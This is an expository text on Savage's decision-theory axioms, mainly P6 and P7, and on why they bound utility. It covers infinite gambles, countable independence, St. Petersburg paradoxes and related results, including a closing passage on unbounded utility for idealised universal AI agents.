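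P6 also implies continuity. Suppose the woman ranks a dry picnic at the lake above the museum, and the museum above a picnic in the rain. If we mix the two picnics and raise the probability of the dry one from 0 to 1, the mixture goes from worse than the museum to better. At the point where it stops being worse, she is indifferent between the mixture and the museum. If she strictly preferred either one there, then by P6 she would still prefer it after a small enough change in the probability, so her preference couldn't switch at that point.

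The VNM proof now gives a utility function u whose expected value, calculated with the probabilities derived from bets, ranks all finite gambles. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once we choose a zero and a unit.

We can use the same coin to measure the woman's utilities. We give the dry picnic a utility of 1 and the wet one 0. If she is indifferent between an afternoon at the museum and a picnic that is dry on 20 of the 32 sequences and wet on the rest, the museum has a utility of 20/32, or 0.625. Going to the lake tomorrow has an expected utility equal to her probability of no rain, which is between 0.687 and 0.719. That whole range is above 0.625, so her five choices about rain were precise enough to show that she should go to the lake.

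### What P6 excludes

P6 is Savage's Archimedean axiom. Like VNM continuity, it excludes outcomes so good or bad that no chance of them is small enough to ignore. It also applies to events, so it excludes infinitesimal probabilities. Suppose an agent would rather bet on a meteor destroying the city tomorrow than on something impossible, but considers the meteor less likely than any given sequence of coin flips, however long. P6 requires that the states can be split into finitely many events, each less likely than the meteor. The agent violates P6 because any such split will contain at least one event that it considers at least as likely as the meteor.

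The mathematician Bernard Koopman objected to this consequence. Suppose a marksman fires at a wall. An exact point on the bullet could hit an exact line on the wall, but the bullet could not land nowhere. Koopman thought the possible event must be more likely than the impossible one, although both have a numerical probability of zero. Savage answered that exact points and lines are idealisations. A small dot has a positive probability of hitting a narrow band, and he thought it was a matter of taste what to say when the dot shrinks to a point and the band to a line. His answer seems right for bets anyone could settle, but it gives no independent reason to exclude infinitesimals.

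P6 also requires infinitely many states. Suppose there were only finitely many, and let s be the least likely state that isn't null. If x is better than y, a bet that pays x in s and y otherwise is better than getting y for certain. P6 would then let us split the states into events so small that a bet on any one of them is worse than the bet on s. But at least one of these events contains a state that isn't null and is therefore at least as likely as s, so a bet on that event can't be worse than the bet on s.

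The same reasoning shows that every event of positive probability can be divided into smaller events of positive probability. Savage proves the stronger result that any event contains a part with whatever fraction of its probability we choose. An agent that distinguished only the six outcomes of a die roll could not divide them this way, so it could not satisfy P6, even if its preferences fitted expected utility perfectly.

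### A proof that avoids lotteries

Abdellaoui and Wakker argue that Savage made his proof harder, and his theorem less general, by going through von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their lotteries can have any probabilities at all, so Savage needed enough events to match every one. Abdellaoui and Wakker keep P1 to P5 and replace P6 with two conditions that follow from Savage's assumptions:

- Archimedeanity: there is no infinite sequence of equally likely, non-overlapping events that are not null.
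- Solvability: suppose f is worse than g, but becomes better than g if we replace y with the better outcome x throughout some event. Then replacing y with x in just part of that event makes f exactly as good as g.

To find probabilities, we choose a small event and repeatedly cut equally likely events out of the remaining states. Archimedeanity ensures that this process ends, leaving n equally likely events and a remainder less likely than any of them. If an event is at least as likely as k of these combined but less likely than k + 1, its probability lies between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/n. Suppose n is 20, and rain is at least as likely as six of the events combined but less likely than seven. Then the probability of rain is between 6/21 and 7/20, or about 0.286 and 0.35. Starting with a less likely event gives a narrower range, and the method doesn't require a fair coin.

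To define utility, they fix a good outcome M and a bad outcome m. Any outcome x between them is as good as some act that gives M in one event and m otherwise, and u(x) is the probability of that event. They then prove that, within any event, the agent is indifferent between getting x throughout and getting M in a share u(x) of the event and m in the rest. Replacing every outcome of an act in this way leaves only M and m, and the total probability of M is the act's expected utility. The VNM proof ends with the same kind of replacement, but here it is made inside acts, and the agent never has to rank lotteries.

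Their theorem covers some cases that Savage's does not. One is an agent that cares only about winning or losing and faces finitely many equally likely states, such as the faces of a die. Another is a case where the states are the fractions from 0 up to but not including 1, and all probabilities and utilities are fractions too. But solvability is still a strong requirement. If the world has finitely many states, the theorem allows only two levels of outcome. With a third, we could replace the worst outcome with the middle one in an indivisible event, but we couldn't get an equally good improvement by substituting the best outcome in only part of that event. So the theorem still doesn't cover Suppes's bread distributor, who faces two states and several possible profits.

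Abdellaoui and Wakker accept that the choice between P6 and their conditions is partly a matter of taste. Their proof is easier to follow, and it shows that much of the richness in P6 was there to reach the VNM theorem. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, had already derived utility without going through that theorem, in another system like Savage's.

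### Beliefs from choices

P1 to P6 imply the existence of the probabilities that the VNM axioms take as given, and determine how an agent must treat events whose chances nobody knows. A VNM agent must be indifferent between a $100 bet on a fair coin and a $100 bet on an equally likely business success only because both bets are described as the same lottery. In Savage's framework, the two events are equally probable for an agent by definition if the agent is indifferent between the bets.

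Preference given an event yields conditional probability as well. F is likelier than G given E if "E and F" is likelier than "E and G". Applying the theorem to these preferences gives

P(F given E) = P(E and F) / P(E),

provided E is not null. If the woman gives a falling barometer a probability of 0.4, and a falling barometer followed by rain a probability of 0.24, her probability of rain given a falling barometer is 0.6. This describes bets she would make now that are called off unless the barometer falls. Savage also reads it as the probability she would hold after seeing it fall. That reading assumes she will carry out her present plan, because the axioms constrain preferences at a single time.

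*Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes tests for the choices of AI models, points out that Savage's axioms apply to a ranking of every act, whereas real data contain only finitely many choices. It instead uses a condition that Echenique and Saito published in 2015. A finite set of choices between monetary bets meets this condition exactly when one set of probabilities, all positive, and one utility function could explain all the choices. The utility function must be one in which extra money never becomes more valuable as the agent gets richer. Choices that pass this test fit expected utility, but the agent could still violate P1 to P6 in other choices.

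The six axioms guarantee expected utility only for finite gambles. Savage admitted that this might look like almost no restriction in practice, because we could round a human lifespan to the nearest second and ignore the chance of living past a thousand years, which would leave finitely many possibilities. He wanted to cover infinite gambles anyway, because treating quantities such as income as continuous makes problems much easier. P1 already requires the agent to rank infinite gambles, including the St. Petersburg gamble, but P2 to P6 do not force the ranking to follow expected utility. Savage constructed preferences that satisfy all six axioms but depart from expected utility over some infinite gambles. P1 to P6 also allow utility to be unbounded, which P7 does not.

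## Savage's seventh axiom and why it bounds utility

Savage could have extended his theorem to infinite gambles by postulating that acts rank by their expected utility whenever it exists. He saw no serious objection to this, but he had tried to use only postulates that express intuitive standards of consistency, and this one rested more on mathematical experience. He used P7 to try to get nearly the same result from a postulate closer to the sure-thing principle.

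Let g(s) be the outcome that act g gives in state s. P7 has two halves, which apply to any acts f and g and any event E:

- If g(s) ≼ f given E for every state s in E, then g ≼ f given E.
- If f ≼ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≼ g given E.

Suppose the woman planning her outing finds the museum at least as good as every picnic the weather could give her. The first half of P7 then implies that the museum is at least as good as going to the lake. If she instead finds every possible picnic at least as good as the museum, the second half implies that going to the lake is at least as good as the museum. The museum is a certain outcome, but the act f can also be a gamble, in which case P7 compares the whole of f with each of g's outcomes. The proof that utility is bounded depends on allowing f to be a gamble.

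### Dominance or continuity?

In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) describes the usual way to prove an expected utility theorem, which is to prove it first for finite gambles and then extend it to infinite ones with a monotonicity or continuity condition. Savage's proof uses P7 for this extension, which is why people often group P7 with continuity conditions.

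Suppose the utility of a country walk depends on the exact temperature and can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, on a scale where a dry picnic has a utility of 1 and a wet one 0. The walk has infinitely many possible outcomes, so P1 to P6 do not determine its overall utility. We divide the states into six events, according to whether the walk's utility falls between 0.2 and 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.4, and so on. In the event where it falls between 0.3 and 0.4, every possible outcome is at most as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance of a dry picnic and a 0.6 chance of a wet one. By P7, the walk as a whole, given that event, is also at most as good as that gamble. By the same reasoning, it is at least as good as a gamble with a 0.3 chance of a dry picnic and a 0.7 chance of a wet one.

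Doing this for all six events places the walk between two finite gambles whose expected utilities differ by 0.1. With sixty events, they differ by 0.01. As the gap closes, the walk's expected utility is the only number that still fits between them.

P7 is a dominance principle, although it functions as a continuity condition. Savage's continuity axiom, P6, concerns small changes to an act, which P7 doesn't mention. Under P7, if an act f is at least as good as each of g's outcomes, then f is at least as good as g. In *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) call P6 "the continuity condition" and P7 "the dominance condition". Baccelli and Hartmann point out that Savage motivated P7 by the sure-thing principle, as he did P2 and P3.

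The first six axioms already imply P7 when g has only finitely many outcomes. The best of those outcomes is at least as good as g, so any act at least as good as that outcome is also at least as good as g. P7 adds something only when g has infinitely many outcomes, because then there may be no best one.

Some authors use a version of P7 that Peter Fishburn published in 1970. It has the same conclusion as Savage's but requires every comparison with a single outcome to be strict. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, proves that the two versions are equivalent given P1, P2 and P6, although Fishburn's looks weaker. Suppose an agent violates Savage's version by preferring g to f even though every outcome of f is at least as good as g. By P6, we can make g slightly worse and still leave it better than f. Every outcome of f is now strictly better than the worsened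 g, so the agent violates Fishburn's version too.

### An agent that breaks only P7

Savage constructed an agent that satisfies P1 to P6 but violates P7 and departs from expected utility, so P7 does not follow from the other axioms. His example needs an unusual kind of probability, which can be illustrated by picking a positive integer at random, with no integer favoured over any other. The probability of an even number is 1/2 and that of a multiple of ten is 1/10, but each particular number has a probability of zero. The probabilities of the individual numbers therefore add up to zero, even though some number is certain to come up.

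Most of probability theory excludes this by assuming countable additivity, which means the probabilities of separate events add up even for an infinite sequence. Savage's axioms allow this because they require only finite additivity, which applies to finitely many events at a time.

In the example, the outcomes are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and the agent ranks acts by

W(f) = U(f) + V(f).

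U(f) is the expected value of the outcome. V(f) is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of the probability that the outcome is at least 1 − ε. It is a bonus for acts whose outcomes cluster arbitrarily close to 1, an upper bound that none of them reaches.

This agent satisfies P1 because W gives every act a number. U and V both add up over separate events, so states in which two acts agree cancel out, as P2 requires. A finite gamble gets no bonus because its best outcome falls short of 1 by some fixed amount. The agent therefore ranks finite gambles by expected value, with u(x) = x, so P3, P4 and P5 hold. Changing an act on an event of probability δ changes W by at most 2δ, so P6 holds.

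Now consider two acts that depend on the random integer n:

| Act | If n is odd | If n is even | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 − 1/n | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| g | 0.5 | 1 − 1/n | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Every outcome has a value below 1, so the agent prefers f to any outcome g could give. P7 then requires f to be at least as good as g, but the agent prefers g. The agent's utilities all lie between 0 and 1, so bounded utility is not enough to satisfy P7.

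The bonus exists only because the probabilities are not countably additive. If they were countably additive, the probability of an outcome within ε of 1 would shrink to zero as ε does, and V would be zero for every act. Savage suggested that a theory built on countable additivity might need little or nothing like P7.

The same random integer shows that P7 is a weak form of dominance. Suppose an agent satisfies all seven axioms, and act f gives an outcome with utility 0.5 for every integer n, while act g gives one with utility 0.5 + 1/(4n). Then g is better in every state. But the first thousand integers together have probability zero, and the improvement after them is less than 1/4,000, so the expected improvement is also less than 1/4,000. The same argument works for any cutoff, however large, so the expected improvement is zero and the agent is indifferent between f and g. P7 allows this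 because it only implies that one act is at least as good as another.

The forum post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* argues that Savage's framework always produces ties like this when there are countably many states. With uncountably many, the post's proof needs an extra axiom of set theory. The construction also needs infinitely many levels of utility, because the improvements have to shrink towards zero. An agent that cares only about winning or losing has no such ties.

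### P7 makes P3 redundant

P3 requires a better outcome to remain better given any event that is not null. Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, showed that P3 follows from Savage's other axioms. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 Is Redundant"*, correct the paper's statements of P5 and P6 and add that the result needs neither, so a short proof can derive P3 from P1, P2, P4 and P7 alone.

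Suppose an agent prefers $100 to $0, but prefers $0 to a bet that pays $100 if it rains and $0 otherwise. This violates P3. It also violates P7, under which $0 can't be better than the bet because it is no better than either of the bet's payoffs. By the same reasoning and P2, if one outcome is better than another, it is never worse given any event, and equally good outcomes remain equally good.

We still have to show that the better outcome is strictly better unless the event is null. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the rain bet and nothing. A bet on an impossible event pays nothing, so the agent is also indifferent between that bet and the rain bet. By P4, this indifference holds for every pair of prizes, so all outcomes are equally good given rain. P7 then makes all acts equally good given rain, including acts with infinitely many outcomes, so rain is null.

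Harju and colleagues prove that P3 is the only redundant axiom of the seven. For each of the others, they describe an agent that violates that axiom and satisfies the rest. They suggest that this escaped notice because people assumed somebody had already checked, and because courses usually teach the theory for finite gambles. That version omits P7, and without P7, P3 is not redundant. Someone who drops P7 to avoid bounded utility must therefore keep P3. Otherwise the remaining axioms would allow an agent that wants the worse outcome whenever it rains.

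### Why utility must be bounded

Utility can be unbounded even if every outcome has finite utility. The first six axioms already exclude outcomes of infinite utility, which is what Pascal took salvation to be. If an agent valued every extra dollar equally and there was no limit to how many dollars it could have, its utility for money would be unbounded, but any particular sum would have a finite utility.

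If an agent satisfies P1 to P7 and its utilities have no upper limit, we can derive a contradiction by finding two acts that must be equally good although one must also be better than the other.

P7 implies that an agent is indifferent between any two acts f and g that are each at least as good as every outcome. Since f is at least as good as every outcome g could give, f is at least as good as g by P7. By the same argument, g is at least as good as f.

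Next we construct a St. Petersburg act whose prizes are measured in utility instead of dollars. The first six axioms let us divide any event into two equally likely parts, so repeated halving gives events B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Any states left over have a total probability of zero, and we add them to B₁. Since utility has no upper limit, we can find outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that there are outcomes with exactly these utilities and another with a utility of 3.

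| Event | Probability | Utility of f's prize | Utility of g's prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| B₂ | 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| B₃ | 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| B₄ | 1/16 | 16 | 16 |
| … | … | … | … |

Each event adds 1 to f's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. This alone doesn't show that f is better than every outcome, because f is an infinite gamble, but we can compare f with a capped version of itself.

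Suppose an outcome has a utility of 1,000. Let the capped act give the same prizes as f in the first 1,000 events and the 1,000th prize in all later ones. This is a finite gamble with an expected utility of 1,001, so it is better than the outcome. In the later events, every prize f gives is better than the 1,000th, so by P7 f is at least as good as the capped act there. The two acts are the same in the earlier events, so by P2 f is at least as good as the capped act overall, and therefore better than the outcome. The same argument works for any other outcome if the cap is high enough.

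So f is better than every outcome. Another act, g, gives a better prize than f in B₁ and the same prizes everywhere else. B₁ has probability 1/2, so it is not null, and g is strictly better than f by P3. Therefore g is also better than every outcome. But two acts that are each at least as good as every outcome must be equally good, so the agent would have to be indifferent between f and g while preferring g. Utility must therefore have an upper limit. The same proof with ever worse outcomes shows that it must also have a lower limit.

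The contradiction disappears if utility is bounded, because the prizes can't keep doubling in utility. An act can still be better than every outcome. For example, the random integer n might determine a prize with utility 1 − 1/n, so that no outcome reaches 1. That act has an expected utility of 1, as do all other acts that are better than every outcome, so the agent can consistently be indifferent between them.

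The theorem does not determine how far apart the upper and lower limits on utility are. The difference in utility between the best and worst possibilities could be a trillion times, or 10¹⁰⁰ times, the difference between a dry picnic and a wet one.

### A discovery or a defect?

When Savage published P7 in 1954, he did not know that it bounded utility. He proved that expected utility governs preferences between acts whose utilities lie between fixed limits, but did not think it interesting enough to ask whether the same was true of other acts. He came close to assuming that there were no other acts. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had given a reason to think utility was bounded, in a letter that Daniel Bernoulli partly reproduced. Savage himself felt that, theology aside, no act has infinite utility, and he noted that postulating this would amount to assuming bounded utility.

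Savage decided against assuming bounded utility because it would be awkward in practice. Statisticians often treat the loss from a wrong estimate as proportional to the square of the error, which has no upper limit if the error has none. Assuming bounded utility would have contradicted every such calculation. Savage thought that squared error was never really reasonable for enormous errors, but that these were usually so improbable that the simplification did no harm. He preferred to allow unbounded cases and handle them with caution.

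Some years later, Savage and Fishburn discovered that P1 to P7 imply bounded utility anyway. Fishburn published the proof in 1970, though it is essentially Savage's. In a footnote to the 1972 edition of his book, Savage reported the discovery and said it had surprised him. Wakker notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow reported the same result for a similar set of axioms in 1971.

One can read the theorem as a discovery that utility is bounded. The axioms are simple consistency conditions, while the belief that utility is unbounded usually comes from extending a rule, such as "twice as many happy lives are twice as good", to numbers of lives nobody has had to choose between. If the axioms and the rule conflict, it seems safer to give up the rule.

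That argument has some force, but much of P7's appeal comes from ordinary choices, in which no gamble is better than every one of its possible payoffs. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally, and two shops sell the same St. Petersburg ticket, one for $1 and the other for $2. Whichever shop it buys from, the agent would rather have the gamble than any amount it could end up with. P7 therefore implies that the two purchases are equally good, even though the cheaper one leaves the agent a dollar richer whatever the ticket pays. A defender of bounded utility would blame the assumption that every dollar is worth the same, but someone who already accepts that assumption has a clear reason to doubt P7.

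Wakker reads the theorem as evidence of a flaw in Savage's axioms. He blames the part of P1 that requires the agent to rank every act, whereas others had mainly blamed P6 and P7. If utility is unbounded, some acts have unbounded expected utility, and he knows of no sensible way to rank them all. He shows that unbounded utility is compatible with Savage's other postulates if the agent need not rank such acts. A commenter on *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* had also taken bounded utility as a sign of faulty axioms, and reformulated Savage's theory with countable additivity to avoid the bound.

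The proof fits either reading, because it shows only that unbounded utility conflicts with the axioms taken together. P6 supplies the infinite sequence of ever less likely events, and Savage's framework counts any assignment of prizes to those events as an act. P1 requires the agent to rank that act, and P7 forces the tie. Gaifman and Liu doubt that a decision theory has to deal with such acts. They think it should handle choices between finitely many options with finitely many outcomes, which would make P7 unnecessary.

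## Infinite gambles without the seventh axiom

An agent that satisfies P1 to P6 but not P7 can have unbounded utility, but its preferences between infinite gambles need not follow expected utility. The same is true of an agent that satisfies only the VNM axioms. Savage's example of an agent that violates only P7 relied on a random integer, but such agents are also possible with ordinary, countably additive probabilities.

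### An agent that cares only about infinite lotteries

Suppose a VNM agent compares lotteries with infinitely many prizes, and the same four axioms apply to all of them. The lottery L gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8 and so on through an endless list of outcomes. An agent can obey all four axioms and be indifferent between all the outcomes, yet prefer L to every one of them.

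To construct the agent's preferences, we give every lottery a number V and let the agent prefer higher numbers. Each outcome gets 0 and L gets 1. A mixture of two lotteries gets the probability-weighted average of their numbers. For example, L is an even chance of x₁ or another lottery, L′, which gives x₂ with probability 1/2, x₃ with probability 1/4 and so on. Since V is 0 for x₁ and 1 for L, it must be 2 for L′. Whenever the numbers already chosen don't determine a lottery's V, we can choose it freely. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, guarantees that we can extend V to every lottery this way, but it doesn't give a formula for V.

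The agent satisfies completeness and transitivity because it ranks lotteries by a number. It satisfies continuity and independence because V averages over mixtures as expected utility does. Its utility function over outcomes is constant, so expected utility would make it indifferent between all lotteries. But it prefers L, even though it thinks all of L's prizes are equally good. Adding V to an ordinary expected utility gives an agent that also satisfies P1 to P6, even in a version of Savage's theory with countably additive probabilities, so countable additivity is not enough to replace P7.

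### Countable independence

The natural remedy is to strengthen independence. The usual axiom implies that if we replace finitely many parts of a mixture with better ones, the mixture improves. Countable independence extends this to infinitely many parts. As Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, define it, it applies to any lotteries A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, … and any probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1:

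- If Aᵢ ≼ Bᵢ for every i, then p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … ≼ p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + …
- If, in addition, Aᵢ ≺ Bᵢ for some i with positive probability, then the second mixture is strictly better.

This rules out the agent that prefers L. Every prize in L is exactly as good as x₁, so L must be exactly as good as a mixture that always gives x₁, which is x₁ itself.

Countable independence also restores the bound on utility. Suppose an agent satisfies the VNM axioms and countable independence, and its utility has no upper limit. Then there is a St. Petersburg lottery S whose prizes have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. S is better than each of its prizes, which we can show by comparing it with capped versions of itself, as in the proof from P7. We can then build two mixtures with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first from S's prizes and the second from infinitely many copies of S. Each part of the second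 is better than the matching part of the first, so the second mixture is strictly better. But both mixtures are equal to S, so S would have to be strictly better than itself, which is impossible.

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, states the following result and credits it to David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick (1954) and Peter Hammond (1998). Complete, transitive and continuous preferences over these lotteries satisfy countable independence if and only if the expected value of some bounded utility function represents them. Extending the VNM axioms this way therefore requires bounded utility, which Fishburn also derived from P1 to P7.

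### A contradiction without utility functions

Wakker blamed Savage's bound on the requirement that the agent rank every act. That suggests letting the agent have no view about some infinite lotteries. But three conditions already contradict each other, and none of them requires preferences to be complete or even transitive:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utility: there are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that x₀ is worse than an even chance of x₀ or x₁, x₁ is worse than an even chance of x₀ or x₂, x₂ is worse than an even chance of x₀ or x₃, and so on.
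- Dominance: if we replace every part of an infinite mixture with something strictly better, the mixture gets strictly better.

For instance, x₀ might be saving nobody, and each later outcome might save three times as many people as the one before. Let S give x₀ with probability 1/2, x₁ with probability 1/4, x₂ with probability 1/8 and so on. We replace each prize with an even chance of x₀ or the next outcome in the list:

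| Probability | Prize in S | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | x₀ | x₀ or x₁ |
| 1/4 | x₁ | x₀ or x₂ |
| 1/8 | x₂ | x₀ or x₃ |
| … | … | … |

By dominance, the new lottery is strictly better than S. But it gives x₁ with probability 1/4, x₂ with probability 1/8 and so on, which leaves probability 1/2 for x₀. The new lottery is therefore identical to S, so the agent prefers S to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

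An agent with no view about S must therefore give up dominance as well as completeness. An agent that treats all lotteries of infinite expected utility as equally good also violates dominance, because it would be indifferent between a St. Petersburg ticket and a coin toss that gives it the ticket on heads and nothing on tails.

If there are arbitrarily bad outcomes as well as arbitrarily good ones, an even weaker kind of dominance is enough for a contradiction. Suppose doing nothing has a utility of 0, and a lottery has prizes with utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize is twice as likely as the next, so if we pair the first prize with the second, the pair has an expected utility of (2 × 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3. The third and fourth together have an expected utility of −3, and every later pair is also worse than nothing. If we instead set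 the first prize aside and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first two pairs have expected utilities of 1 and 9, and every part of the lottery, including the first prize, is better than nothing. The same lottery can therefore be divided entirely into parts worse than nothing or entirely into parts better than nothing. To avoid the contradiction, the agent must deny that a lottery is better than nothing whenever all its parts are.

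Bounded utility avoids these contradictions, but it makes expected utility theory timid, meaning that the theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The alternatives are also unattractive. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any theory of how to value gambles that is not timid must be reckless or violate transitivity. Under a reckless theory, one should give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.

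### Lin's trip to Long Beach

We can't tell from these contradictions which condition to drop. Russell and Isaacs argue against unbounded utility by showing how it can lead someone to lose money for nothing. Their character Lin values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. She owns a St. Petersburg ticket, A, which pays $2 if a coin lands heads on the first flip, and the prize doubles with each extra flip needed to get heads. She wouldn't sell it for any sum of money. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 plus ticket B, which works the same way with a different coin, in exchange for A. The round trip to Long Beach costs $50.

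| Plan | What Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | A |
| Go and swap | B and $50 |
| Go but keep A | A, minus $50 |

Lin likes the second plan best, so she goes. On the doorstep she reads on her phone that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, which makes B worth $16. Swapping would now get her $116, but A is worth more to her than any sum, so she keeps A and goes home with $50 less than she started with. The same would have happened whatever B's result was, because B always pays a finite sum. She has followed the third plan, which leaves her $50 worse off than staying at home, however the coins land. If she hadn't preferred B and $50 to A, the same argument would work with the tickets exchanged.

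Lin could avoid this loss by predicting that she won't swap and staying at home. But in another version of the story, looking ahead costs her $50. B's owner will visit unless she pays $50 to prevent it. If he comes, he will tell her what A pays and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows that she would accept, because any result for A is worse than an unresolved ticket. She would end up with B minus $100, which she now considers worse than A minus $50, so she pays to prevent the visit. She would have been $50 better off letting him come and refusing the swap.

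In both versions, free information harms Lin. The statistician I. J. Good proved that, under suitable idealisations, it never harms someone who maximises expected utility in the ordinary way. Lin would also reject good advice. Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and preferences has seen B's result but may only tell her what to do. The friend will tell her to keep A whatever the result was, but beforehand Lin would rather commit to the swap.

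Russell and Isaacs trace these problems to a violation of the countable sure-thing principle, which extends the businessman's reasoning about the election to an infinite sequence of events. If one act is at least as good as another given each event, it is at least as good overall, and it is strictly better overall if it is also strictly better given at least one of them. Lin prefers A given any result for B, and she prefers B given any result for A, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other. If only the probabilities of outcomes matter, the principle amounts to countable independence.

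They argue that two of the main reasons for accepting the ordinary sure-thing principle apply equally to the countable version. People who violate the ordinary principle can choose plans that are certain to turn out worse than another plan, and can pay to avoid free information. This argument makes a stronger case for bounded utility than P7's intuitive appeal does, because it shows what goes wrong for an agent whose utility is unbounded.

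### Infinite utility without unbounded utility

Countable independence bounds utility only in combination with continuity. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who might go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She compares lotteries by their probability of the aquarium and considers the probability of the park only to break ties, so she prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. Her preferences violate continuity, and no real-valued utility function can represent them. But they satisfy countable independence, even though the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, relative to staying at home.

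To state their general result, we say that B is at least twice as good as A, relative to a baseline Z, if an even chance of B or Z is at least as good as A. For complete and transitive preferences over lotteries with countably many prizes, Russell and Isaacs show that these conditions are equivalent:

- The preferences satisfy countable independence.
- They satisfy ordinary independence, and no infinite sequence of lotteries exists in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to the same baseline.
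- We can represent each outcome by a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1, and compare expected values one entry at a time, as in Hausner's theorem.
- We could add new outcomes so that every lottery is exactly as good as some outcome, while preserving ordinary independence and dominance.

The sequences can be infinitely long, and can even continue past infinity using the ordinal numbers, but the first number always matters most. An agent can therefore have infinitely many levels of importance below the top one, but there must be a top level, so outcomes can't keep getting infinitely better without end. Pascal could consistently value salvation infinitely more than anything on earth. If lives could be any length, though, nobody could consistently value every extra year equally. Russell and Isaacs admit that this structure surprises them and that they could not have motivated it by intuition.

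The last of the four conditions explains why Lin can't name a fair price for her ticket. The ticket is better than anything worth no more than some sum of money, but worse than anything worth more than every sum, because it is certain to pay only a finite sum. Adding infinitely valuable outcomes to her options would therefore not give her a fair price.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) gives the St. Petersburg gamble a precise infinite value and argues that this removes a common reason for bounding utility. It uses the hyperreals, which add infinite and infinitesimal numbers to the real numbers. If ω is the infinite number that results from adding 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, the gamble is worth log₂(ω), rounded down, and a half chance of the gamble is worth half as much. The value depends on the order of addition. Summing up the scale of prizes gives log₂(ω), while summing over the coin flips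 gives ω. Ord also has to give up continuity or allow infinitesimal probabilities, because any positive real probability of a prize worth ω is better than getting the St. Petersburg gamble for sure.

Lin would still have lost her $50 if she had used these numbers, because on the doorstep A would still have had an infinite value and B a value of $16.

### Whether infinite gambles ever arise

Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg paradox in 1965 by saying that anyone who offers the game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* (2023) answers that nobody has to guarantee the prizes. If the probability of being paid falls slowly enough as the prize grows, the expected value is still infinite. Goodsell also objects to drawing conclusions about physics from decision theory. If utility grows with the number of happy lives, Jeffrey's argument requires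 the expected number of lives to be finite, which is a claim about the universe, like a claim about how much gold it will ever contain.

In an example from Ord that involves no bookmaker, humanity faces the same unknown chance of extinction every year, and we consider every rate between 0 and 1% equally likely. There is a 1/2 probability that the rate is between 0.5% and 1%, which gives humanity an expected lifespan of at least 100 years. There is a 1/4 probability that it is between 0.25% and 0.5%, which gives at least 200 years, and so on. Each range adds at least 50 years to humanity's overall expected lifespan, which is therefore infinite, like the expected payoff of the St. Petersburg gamble.

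The expected duration in this example is infinite only because of extremely low rates. If we exclude rates below one in a trillion, it falls to about 2,300 years, and if we exclude only those below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it is about 22,600 years. Someone could reasonably say that a finite model is good enough here, but they would need a reason to be certain that the rate isn't below their cutoff.

The problem is worse for an idealised AI that assigns some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, giving less to those that need longer programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed probabilities of this kind in 1964. A short program can describe an enormous number, so the utilities at stake can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, with such probabilities, the expected values of a computable utility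 function converge if and only if the function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that if the AI's utility function is computable and unbounded and depends only on what the AI perceives, every choice is an infinite gamble and the AI cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

De Blanc suggests several solutions, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using an uncomputable utility function, but thinks bounded utility may be the simplest. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly restricts utility for AIXI, the best-known model of such an agent. To ensure that a best policy exists, it requires utility to be continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. This condition differs from the VNM continuity axiom, but it also implies that utility is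 bounded, because the space of possible histories is compact.

The theorems show that an agent that assigns nonzero probability to every computable hypothesis can't assume it will never face infinite gambles. They don't show that practical AI systems face such gambles, because no real system can compute these probabilities.

### Which mixtures to allow

A more careful reply is to accept some infinite lotteries but deny that we can always mix infinitely many of them. The VNM theorem needs only finite mixtures. If the probabilities of extreme outcomes always fall fast enough, every lottery can have a finite expected utility even though utility is unbounded. The lottery S in the proofs above would then not be one of the agent's options. *Utility need not be bounded* instead rewrites Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility.

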